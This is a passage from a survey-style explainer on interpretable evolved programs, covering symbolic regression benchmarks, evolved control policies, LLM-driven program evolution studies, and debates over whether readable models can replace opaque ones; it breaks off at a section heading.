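For each scientific dataset, Imai Aldeia and colleagues print the formula that came closest to the accepted law in size and accuracy. Four of these formulas are below, with the signs written out. Every column of data was first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard spread, so the constants have no physical meaning.

| Law | Accepted relationship | Closest formula | R² |
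|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt (pulsating stars) | brightness changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the period P | −0.94 \* log P | 0.97 |
| Hubble (receding galaxies) | speed is proportional to distance D | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |
| Kepler (planets) | period is proportional to a^1.5, where a is the distance from the Sun | 1.98 \* tanh(0.66 \* a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Newton (gravity) | force is proportional to m1 \* m2 / r² | 0.34 \* m1 / (0.83 \* m2 − 0.09 / m1) + 1.13 | 0.90 |

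Imai Aldeia and colleagues count only Leavitt's law as recovered. An evolutionary system called ITEA found it, but the task was easier than it looks, because the data apparently contained the logarithm already and the search had to find only a straight line. They give the formula a size of three nodes, which is possible only if "log P" is a single variable.

The formula for Kepler's law has an R² of 1.00 but is wrong. Because tanh levels off at 1, the predicted period can never exceed 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76 in the rescaled units. If the dataset's six rows are the six planets that Kepler knew, this limit is roughly 40 years, but Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun. A reader who knows tanh can find this fault without any new data, which would be much harder with a neural network.

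The formula for gravity is more obviously wrong, since it leaves out the distance r and divides by one of the masses. Anyone who knows some physics would reject it, even though it explains 90% of the variation.

The rescaling may explain part of the failure. It leaves a straight line straight, but it turns a^1.5 into a longer expression, in which the search has to add one constant to a before taking the power and subtract another afterwards. Noise is another difficulty, because Hubble's measurements scatter so much that a longer formula can score higher than the true law by fitting the scatter. On almost every dataset, the methods found formulas that were either longer and more accurate than the accepted law or shorter and less accurate.

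So a good R² and a short formula are not enough to show that a search has found the right relationship. In response to criticism of SRBench, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024) built a smaller set of artificial problems that tests separate abilities, including whether a method ignores irrelevant variables and whether its formulas work outside the range of the training data, a test the tanh formula would fail.

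### Policies for robots and games

In control tasks, the evolved program is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current measurements. It is scored on how well the machine or player does over a whole trial. The usual alternatives are neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, which also improve by trial and error.

A standard exercise is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Here is a complete policy for it, written by hand to show the form that an evolved one could take:

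```
if angle + 0.5 * turning_speed > 0:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

Angles and speeds to the right are positive. Suppose the pole leans 4 degrees to the right but is swinging back to the left at 10 degrees per second. The sum is 4 − 5 = −1, so the policy pushes left, which slows the swing before the pole passes the upright position. A rule that used only the angle would push right and make the pole overshoot. A reader can also see that the policy does not use the cart's position, so nothing prevents the cart from drifting off the end of its track.

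Researchers have evolved such policies in several forms. One system by Hein and colleagues evolves equations from recorded data instead of live trials, which could suit an industrial plant, where testing random policies would be dangerous. *BASIL* (2025) points out that this method cannot adapt while the machine is running, and instead evolves short lists of rules through live trials. Custode and Iacca evolved decision trees and later extended them to actions that vary continuously, such as motor force. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes evolved traffic-signal programs built from conditions and instructions in a small special-purpose language, and calls the best of them short and easy to interpret.

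For harder tasks, the policies become networks of programs. In a tangled program graph, small linear GP programs form teams. Each program in a team calculates a number from the current measurements, and the program with the highest number determines which team runs next, until the path ends in an action. To explain one decision, a reader therefore has to follow only the teams on that path. Robots have to set several motors at once, so in the version for robots, the last team uses the outputs of all its programs, for example one for each of six motors.

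*Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) reviews the results. Tangled program graphs matched the deep Q-network on single Atari video games, and later versions learned several games with one model. The deep Q-network dates from the mid-2010s, so matching it is little evidence of how the graphs compare with current neural networks. On MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots, a simpler system called MAPLE, which has no branching between teams, generally did better than the older program graphs and matched the newer multi-action graphs with smaller models. These are all evolved policies, so the comparison does not show how any of them would do against a neural network. The paper also reports that genetic programming can reduce the computation a policy needs by orders of magnitude compared with deep reinforcement learning, which would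 be useful on a small robot even if no one reads the program.

Another way to get a readable policy is to train a neural network and then search for a program that imitates it. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* describes a system of this kind, PIRL, and warns that the programming language must be rich enough to express what the network does. Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply if the program then replaces the network, because the program no longer has to explain the network faithfully. It only has to control the machine well enough.

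### Where structured search keeps up

Structured search works best when a task has a few measurements that people understand, the solution takes perhaps ten to thirty steps, and partial solutions score better than no solution. The pole-and-cart task and the clinic timetables meet these conditions. Raw images do not, but Kartezio performed almost as well as neural networks on cell images because its building blocks were filters that already turned pixels into edges and shapes.

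Long programs are hard to evolve mainly because the score gives little guidance. Neural network training can calculate, for each weight, whether a small increase would reduce the error, and then adjust all the weights together. Evolution has only the score of the whole program, which in a task like Checksum stays flat until every step is right. The shortest Push solutions in the 2021 suite have 9 to 33 instructions, far fewer than most software.

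Formulas with many interacting variables are harder to find and harder to read. There are 6,561 ways to fill eight leaves of a formula from three variables, but about 39 trillion ways to fill them from 50. Better search methods may cope with that, but they cannot shorten a formula that needs all its inputs. A small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, and a formula that used each value once, joined by two-input operations such as addition, would have 8,191 nodes. Even a perfect search could not make it readable without larger blocks that each summarise many pixels.

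## Language models as the source of edits

Ordinary mutation and crossover change a program without regard to what its code does. In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model trained on huge amounts of text and code writes the altered programs instead. The rest of the search is much the same. Liang and colleagues say the method applies wherever a program can express the solution and a computer can run it safely and score it reliably.

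### One turn of the loop

Suppose the goal is to predict the next move of a person who plays many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a task that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used for a study described below. Someone supplies a description of the task, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The starting program gives all three moves the same weight, so it predicts each with a probability of 1/3. The system then repeats five steps:

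1. It picks a parent from its stored programs.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent, some other programs with their scores, and instructions.
3. The language model returns a whole new program or a short edit, which lists some lines to find and the lines that replace them.
4. The system runs the new program through the evaluator, usually with quick tests first and expensive ones later.
5. It stores the program if the score is good enough.

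In this example, the model might return the following edit:

```
Before:   weights = [1, 1, 1]

After:    weights = [1, 1, 1]
          weights[last_move] = weights[last_move] + repeat_bonus
```

Each weight divided by the total gives a probability. A separate routine fits the number "repeat_bonus" to recorded games. If the player repeats the last move half the time and otherwise picks the other two equally often, the best bonus is 1, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The score could be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the player's actual moves. The edited program then scores √(1/2 × 1/4), or 0.354, compared with 0.333 for the starting program, so the system keeps the edit.

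*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve, an open-source system, stores its programs. OpenEvolve sorts them into a grid by length and by how much their code differs, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A short program can therefore survive even if a longer one in another cell has a better score.

The prompt can also contain error messages, according to *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026). A program that fails to compile is almost useless to ordinary genetic programming, but a language model can use the compiler's message to repair it.

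### A whole language instead of a fixed list

In ordinary GP, the designer would have had to provide the player's last move as a building block. A language model can use anything in the programming language and its libraries. It has also learned patterns from human code and research. The bonus for repeating a move, for instance, is a known effect in psychology called stickiness, and Wang and colleagues point out that a language model can draw on such existing theories when it proposes a program.

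Designers still set some limits. Wang and colleagues fixed the inputs and outputs of every program, allowed at most ten fitted numbers, and required calculations that an optimiser could adjust smoothly. *EvoSignal* (2026), which uses OpenEvolve to evolve programs for traffic signals, notes that general systems leave the designer to organise the control logic and supply knowledge about traffic. Its programs consist of modules and control the signals without further help from a language model.

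This freedom weakens the usual reason to expect readable programs, because the language model rather than the designer chooses the blocks. Reading the programs also requires knowing the programming language they are written in. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs looks up a value in a table with an instruction that begins "einsum('i,j,k,ijk->'". This is standard notation in numerical Python, but few psychologists would recognise it.

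### Do the edits compile?

The experiments with the Gin tool showed that most random edits to Java code fail to compile. In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) used the same tool to compare random edits with edits from language models. For each of five open-source Java projects, they generated 1,000 random statement edits and 1,000 language model edits. To make each language model edit, Gin picked a block of code, prompted a model for five alternative versions, and used the first one that followed Java's grammar.

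The team chose the models in January 2024. GPT 3.5 Turbo ran on OpenAI's servers, while the smaller Mistral and the much smaller TinyDolphin ran locally.

| Source of edits | Passed all tests, on average | Share of distinct edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 Turbo | 77% | 3–79% |
| Mistral | 31% | 56–100% |
| TinyDolphin | 7% | 74–100% |
| Statement edits | 12% | 78–94% |

With its best prompt, GPT 3.5 Turbo produced 821 edits per thousand that parsed, 783 that compiled and 774 that passed. Most of its failures were edits that didn't parse, and almost everything that compiled also passed. Statement edits mostly failed later. In four of the five projects more than 800 parsed, but on average fewer than half of those compiled and fewer than a fifth passed.

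The models also failed in new ways. Mistral and TinyDolphin sometimes replied in Python or Ruby, or with no code at all. All three models sometimes copied the examples from the prompt instead of editing the code. The simpler prompts, without examples or with only small ones, worked best.

The 77% figure overstates how useful the edits were. Some replies repeated the original code or changed only its comments, so they passed every test the original passed. Many others were duplicates. In the most repetitive combination of project and prompt, only 3% of GPT 3.5 Turbo's edits were distinct, so a thousand requests yielded at most about 30 different programs.

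### Compiling, running and being right

Later studies report different success rates partly because they count different things. *irace-evo* (2025) counts compile errors in C++ code for a packing problem. The study of OpenEvolve's grid evolves rules for freeing memory in language models, and its first check is only that the Python code parses and the libraries it imports are available. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) evolves programs that predict missing connections in a network, and rejects any that fail, take too long or duplicate an earlier one.

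Two more studies require programs to pass tests of their behaviour. *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up business software at Salesforce, some of it written in the Apex language. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) translates parts of a particle-physics simulator to run on graphics processors.

| Study | What the programs had to do | Share that succeeded |
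|---|---|---|
| *irace-evo* | compile | 87% and 80% in two tests |
| *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* | parse and import libraries | about 100% |
| The same study | then reach a minimum score on a small test | 30–40% |
| *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* | run in time, without errors or duplication | 82% with one model, 36% with another |
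| Borra and colleagues | pass all unit tests | 39% with plain OpenEvolve, 98% with the full system |
| Jha and colleagues | compile and pass all required checks | 55% without certificates, 90% with them |

The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because Python does not check names and types before running a program. Most of those programs then failed the first quality test.

Borra and colleagues improved their rate in stages. Plain OpenEvolve produced an average of 7.9 passing programs in 20 attempts. Keeping only passing programs in the population raised this to 9.8, and better prompts and sampling raised it to 13.6. Finally, returning failing programs to the language model for repair raised it to 19.5. The 19.5 average therefore measures the whole system, not the language model's first attempts.

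Jha and colleagues noticed that a language model can repeat a mistake even after the prompt has warned against it. When a program fails, their system records a certificate listing the conflicting choices, the requirement they broke and the evidence. The system checks the resulting restriction, then enforces it by blocking or repairing any later program that contains the same combination of choices before testing it. Certificates add such rules during the search, unlike types and grammars, which set them beforehand.

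The test that gave 55% and 90% varied only settings for how the code runs, and the paper does not report how many proposals the test included. All the test's percentages are multiples of five, so each group may have had as few as 20 proposals.

A higher success rate improved the best program only slightly in each of these studies. In Borra and colleagues' study, the average number of passing programs more than doubled, but the best score rose only from 0.942 to 0.950. The best speed gain was 68.6% with certificates and 66.5% without them. In the link-prediction study, the model with a 36% success rate still reached a training score of 0.878, compared with 0.896 for the other model and 0.5 for guessing. Failed programs waste time and money, but a search can discard them and continue.

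A compile rate can also depend more on the test setup than on the code. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026), three models rewrote faulty C functions. Doubling the permitted length of their answers reduced the share that were cut off by 17 to 30 percentage points, but raised the compile rate by only about one point. Most of the compile failures came from the test setup, which, for example, lacked other parts of the project that the functions needed. Fewer than a fifth came from malformed code.

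A program that passes every test may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Jha and colleagues combined mathematical proofs, physics checks and comparisons with the original code, but they stress that the proofs cover only selected requirements, not whole programs.

A program may also be correct without being an improvement. *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal--Dual Certificates* (2026) tested programs that decide when to cash in a financial contract. None of the selected programs beat ridge regression, the standard statistical method from which the search had started. The generated programs and the standard regression methods differed by less than the uncertainty in the price estimates. According to the paper, the search looks successful if its starting program is counted as a result, because that program was better than anything the language model wrote.

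### From simulated robots to AlphaEvolve

Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced much of this approach in *Evolution through Large Models* in 2022. They used a language model trained on recorded code changes to mutate Python programs that built simulated moving robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied a similar loop to mathematics. It evolved one function while keeping most of the program fixed, and found constructions that mathematicians had not known.

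Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It can evolve code in any programming language and pursue several goals at once. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a different system from the one at Salesforce, criticizes AlphaEvolve for being closed-source and for having a published description too general for others to reproduce it. Outside researchers have therefore built open systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve was still in use in 2026, when *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used it to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's own chips.

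A good final score does not show what such a search has invented. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. They used a language model to label every edit, and its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

The most common edits changed a number that controls the program, such as a step size or a time limit. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score, but the models made them less often. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same search had deleted earlier.

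On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and contained 70% more numerical constants. The additions may be useful, since the scores improved too, but a reader must account for each constant. The final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contests, so someone who wants to understand it could read the edits in order.

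Pelleriti and colleagues also scored the contest programs on private tests that the searches had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

### Learning from an evolved program

Jha and colleagues give a small example of what people can learn by reading evolved code. One of their functions calculates the energy and direction of a particle of light after it hits an electron. Experts had already written a fast version in a project called Celeritas. The evolved version processed 14.9% more inputs per second than the experts' version, and the team compared the two to find out why.

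Part of the explanation is that the evolved code reused the square of a sine it had already calculated, while the experts' code calculated it in a separate helper function. The team then combined the evolved code for directions with the experts' code for energies, and the result was 16.1% faster than Celeritas. They could separate the parts because the program had distinct steps with recognisable purposes. However, they timed only whole functions, so nobody knows how much reusing the squared sine contributed.

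### Programs that describe how people and language models play

Wang and colleagues instead evolved programs to describe behaviour, hoping that differences between the programs would explain differences between the players. The researchers all worked for Google, whose Gemini models were among the players.

The human data came from an existing experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played 300-round games against 15 computer opponents, or bots. Seven of the bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as moving from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight searched the player's moves for patterns to exploit. Wang and colleagues gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the people and had each model play 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 choices per model.

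Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. Their advantage against the bots with fixed patterns probably came from finding the patterns sooner, since people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the games went on.

To look for the reason, the team used AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the edits. Each program receives the result of a round, updates its memory and predicts the player's next move. The team searched for programs that both predicted moves in games not used for fitting and had simple code, as measured by Halstead effort.

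On held-out games, the best evolved programs predicted better than a model from behavioural game theory for all five kinds of player. They did about as well as recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier rounds, on the data from people and GPT OSS 120B, and better on the data from the other three models. Wang and colleagues think the networks overfitted. The networks had only 8 or 16 units in each hidden layer, so a better-designed network might have closed the gap. For every method, the team reported the best of three attempts on the held-out games, so all the scores are slightly optimistic.

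That comparison used the most accurate programs, but the team went on to interpret simpler ones. To find a simpler program, they kept every program on the Pareto front that scored within 0.005 of the best, then chose the one with the lowest Halstead effort. If the best score were 0.470, for example, they would choose the simplest program above 0.465.

All five of the chosen programs learn how well each move pays and keep a record of the opponent. The main difference is how detailed that record is:

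| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | how often the opponent plays each move | 3 numbers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | how often each move follows the previous one | 3 × 3 |
| GPT 5.1 | how often each move follows the previous two | 3 × 3 × 3 |

Suppose an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. Each move occurs a third of the time, so the three-number record doesn't help predict the next move, but the 3 × 3 record shows that paper follows rock. Now suppose the opponent plays every move twice, as in rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. The move after a rock is rock half the time and paper half the time, and only the largest record shows that paper follows two rocks in a row.

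The program for people can still learn to beat the first opponent, because it also records which of its own moves have worked well in similar situations. But the stronger models' programs have much the same part. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the stronger models win more because they keep a more detailed record of the opponent.

Several checks support this idea. Even with its numbers refitted, the program for people predicted each language model less well than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people less well than the program for people did. Most of the accurate programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained some record of the opponent, so the programs the team picked were not unusual in this respect. When the team multiplied the payoffs by ten, the score of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 0.491 to 0.462.

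Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses that fit the data, and suggest testing them by examining the language models' internal calculations. They do not claim that the players make the calculations in the programs. This caution is necessary because two different procedures can predict the same moves, as with Rudin's imitations of black boxes. GPT 5.1 is still opaque even though the program that describes it is readable. The program for people describes an average player, and experts may keep much better records of their opponents.

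The study built on two papers from 2025. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve models of how people and animals learn, selecting mainly for accuracy. Milena Rmus and colleagues also used a language model to write cognitive models, but scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each fitted parameter. According to Wang and colleagues, programs from this line of work matched neural networks while remaining readable. Wang and colleagues could not use the same penalty to find simple programs, because all their programs had the same number of fitted parameters.

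### Language models against ordinary GP

Brownlee and colleagues also compared the two sources of edits in a search for faster Java code, with 1,000 evaluations for each. In all five projects, an edit from a language model gave the largest improvement. The best edit came from Mistral in three projects and from GPT 3.5 Turbo in two, although Mistral's edits passed the tests less than half as often. Mistral's edits were also more varied, which may have helped.

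The language models took longer, however. On one project, a networking library, the search tried 1,000 statement edits in 818 seconds, while the same number of edits from GPT 3.5 Turbo took 6,449 seconds. In 818 seconds, GPT 3.5 Turbo would have supplied 127 edits. At the average pass rates, about 98 of those would pass, compared with 120 of the 1,000 statement edits. On two other projects, running the tests took up more of the time, so the language model had a clear advantage.

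The comparison is less clear for programs written from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and PushGP on the same 25 exercises and found no clear winner. Unlike PushGP, a language model can use a written description of the task, and GPT-4o may have seen solutions to these public exercises during its training. Newer models would probably do better, but they too may have seen the solutions.

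It is also hard to tell how much the evolutionary search improves on the language model alone. Borra and colleagues tested their full search and a single request to a model on seven slow Java functions. On average, the search made the functions 15.2 times faster and the single request made them 7.1 times faster. One function accounts for most of this difference, and without it the averages are 2.7 and 1.3. The two methods also used different language models, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

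Ordinary GP still has an advantage when the designer needs to control the vocabulary. The designer can prompt a language model to use only ten named operations, but the system then has to check that the output uses no others.

### When familiar names mislead

Evolved code from a language model usually looks much more readable than a Push program or a list of registers because it has descriptive names, comments and a familiar layout. But variable names don't affect what the code computes, so a name can become wrong without changing the program's score. For example, a line that calculates an average can evolve into one that calculates a maximum while the variable is still called "average_wait".

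In ordinary GP, a building block keeps its definition throughout the run. If "smaller_of" is correct at the start, it is correct in every program. A language model, however, can rewrite the function without changing its name.

Wang and colleagues prompted the language model to use descriptive names and to write programs that other scientists could understand. But the search measured how understandable a program was by its Halstead effort, which doesn't change when a variable is given a misleading name, so selection did nothing to keep the names accurate.

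Some names in their printed programs need checking. In the program for people, the name "stickiness_bias" suggests a bonus for repeating the last move. The code appears to give the bonus to the move before that, because it uses a stored value before updating it. The fitting procedure can also make the bonus negative, in which case the program would avoid the move and a reader who trusted the name could conclude the opposite of what is true.

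Two of the programs use the name "regret_learning_rate" for different things. In the program for GPT 5.1, it controls how fast the program learns from what the other moves would have earned, which is close to the ordinary meaning of regret. In the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it shifts the values of the other moves towards a fixed neutral reward, regardless of what they would have earned, which is closer to forgetting.

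Such errors are easy to test for when someone suspects them. To check "stickiness_bias", a user could give the program a rock followed by a paper, then raise the bonus. If the name is right, paper will become more likely. None of the studies described here measures how often names or comments in evolved code are wrong, so readers cannot tell how many such checks they need.

Length is a separate problem. The program for people has about 55 lines and the one for GPT 5.1 about 130, even though each was the simplest of the accurate programs for its player. The longer one also has an unused function, "update_opponent_patterns", and repeats its calculation elsewhere. A programmer can explain any single line, but to predict the next move after two losses with rock, they would have to track 27 values for the player's own moves, another 27 for the opponent's, and up to ten fitted numbers.

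Wang and colleagues explain the programs with diagrams and a table of features. These summaries are much easier to understand than the code, but they leave out detail and can repeat a misleading name. The table describes stickiness as a bias towards the player's last action. A reader can test such a summary before relying on it by removing one feature at a time from the program, refitting the remaining parameters and checking whether the predictions get worse in the way the summary implies.

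## Whether readable programs could replace opaque models

The safety case for readable programs is that people can check them before relying on them. A reader can look for faults in the code, edit one line and work out what the edit affects, test each part separately, and sometimes prove that the program will never do a particular thing. People depend mostly on testing to check a large neural network, and they cannot test every input.

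The model that Rudin compared with COMPAS is short enough to show how this works. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and "priors" are earlier offences:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:           predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3:   predict arrest
else if priors are more than 3:            predict arrest
else:                                      predict no arrest
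```

Rudin's summary of the model mentions only age and past crimes, but anyone who reads the first rule can see that it also uses sex. Now suppose a court wants a guarantee that an extra offence never improves a person's prediction. Every adult fits into one of twelve cases:

| Person | 0–1 priors | 2–3 priors | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 18–20 | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| Woman aged 18–20 | no arrest | no arrest | arrest |
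| Anyone aged 21–23 | no arrest | arrest | arrest |
| Anyone aged 24 or over | no arrest | no arrest | arrest |

No row in the table goes from "arrest" back to "no arrest" as priors increase, so the guarantee holds for everyone. But a judge might object that the model predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with no record and not for a man of 24 with three priors. Deleting the first rule would give men aged 18–20 the same predictions as women of that age and change nothing else.

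The proof covers only what the program does. Judging whether the program's predictions are accurate or fair takes data and a view of what fairness requires.

Short models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, because each has over 130 entries. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms would contain one, compared with 3% for a model that uses three facts. She also notes that many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. With a readable model, they could see that a factor was missing and allow for it.

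### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

An algorithm called CORELS, rather than evolution, found these three rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a constant times the number of rules. The second term is the same kind of penalty as parsimony pressure in GP. With a constant of 0.01, a rule is kept only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Unlike GP, CORELS can prove that no other rule list has a better score, and it did so in under a minute on the Florida data behind this model.

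Rudin denies that black boxes generally predict better, based partly on such examples and partly on a theoretical argument. For many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after a term used by the statistician Leo Breiman. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

Noise enlarges the set of models that a test cannot distinguish. In a test on 1,000 people, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 67% of the time typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. At 99% accuracy, it varies by only 0.3 points, so the set is smaller. Noise also makes complicated models fit chance patterns in the training data, which encourages analysts to use simpler ones.

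Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this argument to limit her claim. Predicting a crime or an illness is noisy because people with identical records go on to have different outcomes, whereas the same photograph of a chair always has the same right answer. She accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language, so her argument gives no reason to expect a readable replacement for a language model.

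Rudin, Zhong and colleagues add in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that, for noisy tables of data, users can choose among the good models for other qualities, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. But the argument shows only that simple, accurate models are likely to exist, and finding one may still take a lot of computation and expert time.

Measurements give her claim mixed support. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues predicted which Danish students would finish their degrees, using only grades and the programme they enrolled in. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a random student who finished above a random student who did not:

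| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Grade average and study programme | up to 64.6% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 68.5% |
| Transformer, a newer type of neural network | 69.6% |

Most of the gain came from using any statistical model at all. The transformer correctly ranked only 11 more pairs per 1,000 than logistic regression, which converts a simple weighted sum into a probability. Nielsen and colleagues still call this a trade-off and warn that even logistic regression is less transparent than a grade average.

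Results in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a neural network for tables, look worse for simple models. Its October 2026 leaderboards compare 41 methods, including several large networks pretrained on many tables. On 44 regression datasets, the best of these networks won 87% of its comparisons with other methods, while tuned linear models won 13% of theirs. The linear models were on average 25% behind the best method for each dataset, and the network was 3.5% behind.

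This is strong evidence against relying on linear models, but Rudin had already called them too simple for most problems. She recommends additive models, which fit one curve for each variable and add up the results, and small optimised decision trees. The regression leaderboard doesn't include either of these or any evolved formulas.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) did test such models on 216 real datasets. Additive models and symbolic regression were generally best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions. The methods that searched for small models took significantly longer to train. The study compared readable models only with one another, so neither benchmark establishes how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the best readable model over the best network.

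Reviews of the field disagree too. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still states that making models readable generally makes them less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones.

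Another reply to Rudin is that readable models may not be easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with four models that predicted students' results or house prices. Two were of types that researchers consider interpretable, and two were black boxes. People were asked to anticipate the models' outputs and to identify the most important variable behind a prediction. They scored highest with the black boxes, but the differences in understanding were not significant. When they saw a decision tree, they often assumed that the variable at the top mattered most, even when it did not.

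This result weakens any claim that a model is understandable just because it is a tree or a formula. But the tasks measured what ordinary users learn about typical cases. An inspector looking for a rare fault needs to know how the model works, and the study did not test that.

Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to apply, because under the stronger one somebody would have to decide whether a difference of 1.1 points, as in the Danish results, counts as equal.

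### Two proposals for larger systems

Two proposals on online forums go well beyond models for tabular data. Supporters of the first, which they call constructability, would build AI systems the way programmers build other software. They would start with a simple program in plain code. When the program made a mistake, a language model would propose a change, called a "pull request", which automatic tests, simulations and human reviewers would check before it became part of the program.

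Deep learning corrects a mistake by slightly adjusting a huge number of weights, whereas this method would correct it by changing some lines of readable code. Supporters want many narrow programs, such as one that washes dishes, instead of one system that can do everything. They would confine the language model that writes the code and release only code that reviewers have approved.

Constructability resembles LLM-driven program evolution in that a language model proposes edits and tests determine their fitness. Its main addition is a reviewer who can reject an edit that scores well but makes no sense. It also improves a single program instead of keeping a population, so it could more easily get stuck when progress requires temporarily accepting a worse program.

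*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* suggests that a language model should write a readable chess program instead of choosing the moves. According to the post, people can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but unless they play chess well, they have to trust whoever chose a move. If they understood the program, they could trust its moves even if they could neither judge each move nor understand the language model.

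The post's other example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they cannot test it on every possible question. If the model wrote a set of explicit medical rules instead, a reviewer might be able to prove that no input leads to that recommendation.

This second proposal uses automated code writing mainly as a source of labour. Hand-written rule systems were slow to build. The post's example is IBM's Watson, which took a large team four years. The post's author imagines language models doing a thousand years of programming over a weekend. The proposal does not require evolution, although a population of programs would be one way to organise the work.

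Both proposals are arguments about what might be possible. The strongest measured precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that did not use deep learning before 2020. According to supporters of constructability, it gained more than 700 Elo rating points during that period while its code stayed about the same length. With a 700-point gap, the later version would score about 98% against the earlier one. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result for every game, which makes it unusually easy to test whether an edit helped.

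### When no short program exists

Some tasks may have no readable solution. One commenter on the second proposal argues that every known example of intelligent behaviour comes from a brain or a deep network, and none from a system of written rules. Intelligence may consist of too many details for anyone to follow.

The post's author replies that if this is true, attempts to explain neural networks completely must also fail. A complete, readable account of what a network computes would itself be a readable program for the task. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a full explanation of a network. It is a less convincing defence of replacing networks, because a partial explanation can still be useful. For example, finding the part of a network that produces one dangerous behaviour would not require a readable substitute for the rest.

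Supporters of constructability offer a rough estimate instead. A person who learned one new idea every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per idea, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS. So the program might be no larger than software that already exists.

Even if the estimate is right, one person would need about 14 years to read such a program from start to finish, at one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. It would be readable only in the way large software projects are, with many people each understanding a part.

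### Rules that interact

Dividing a program among readers works only if the parts can be understood separately. Another commenter on the post doubts that they can, because tasks such as judging whether a review is positive have many exceptions, and the special rules for handling them may interact in unexpected ways. The author concedes he has no example of a rule system that does better on such a task, but says some loss of performance would be acceptable in exchange for transparency.

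Dividing a program into modules can greatly reduce the number of cases a reviewer has to check. A program with 20 yes-or-no conditions that can all interact has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Suppose the program instead groups the conditions into four modules of five, each of which returns a single yes or no. Each module has 32 combinations, and the code that joins them has 16, so the reviewer has only 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 cases to check.

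This saving disappears if the modules share variables that any of them can change, or if the task depends on all 20 conditions at once. Strict coding rules help with the shared variables. Some standards for critical software also require every loop to have a fixed limit and forbid functions from calling themselves, so that automatic tools can check more of the program. Types and grammars could impose similar rules on an evolved program from the start.

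### Who reads the code?

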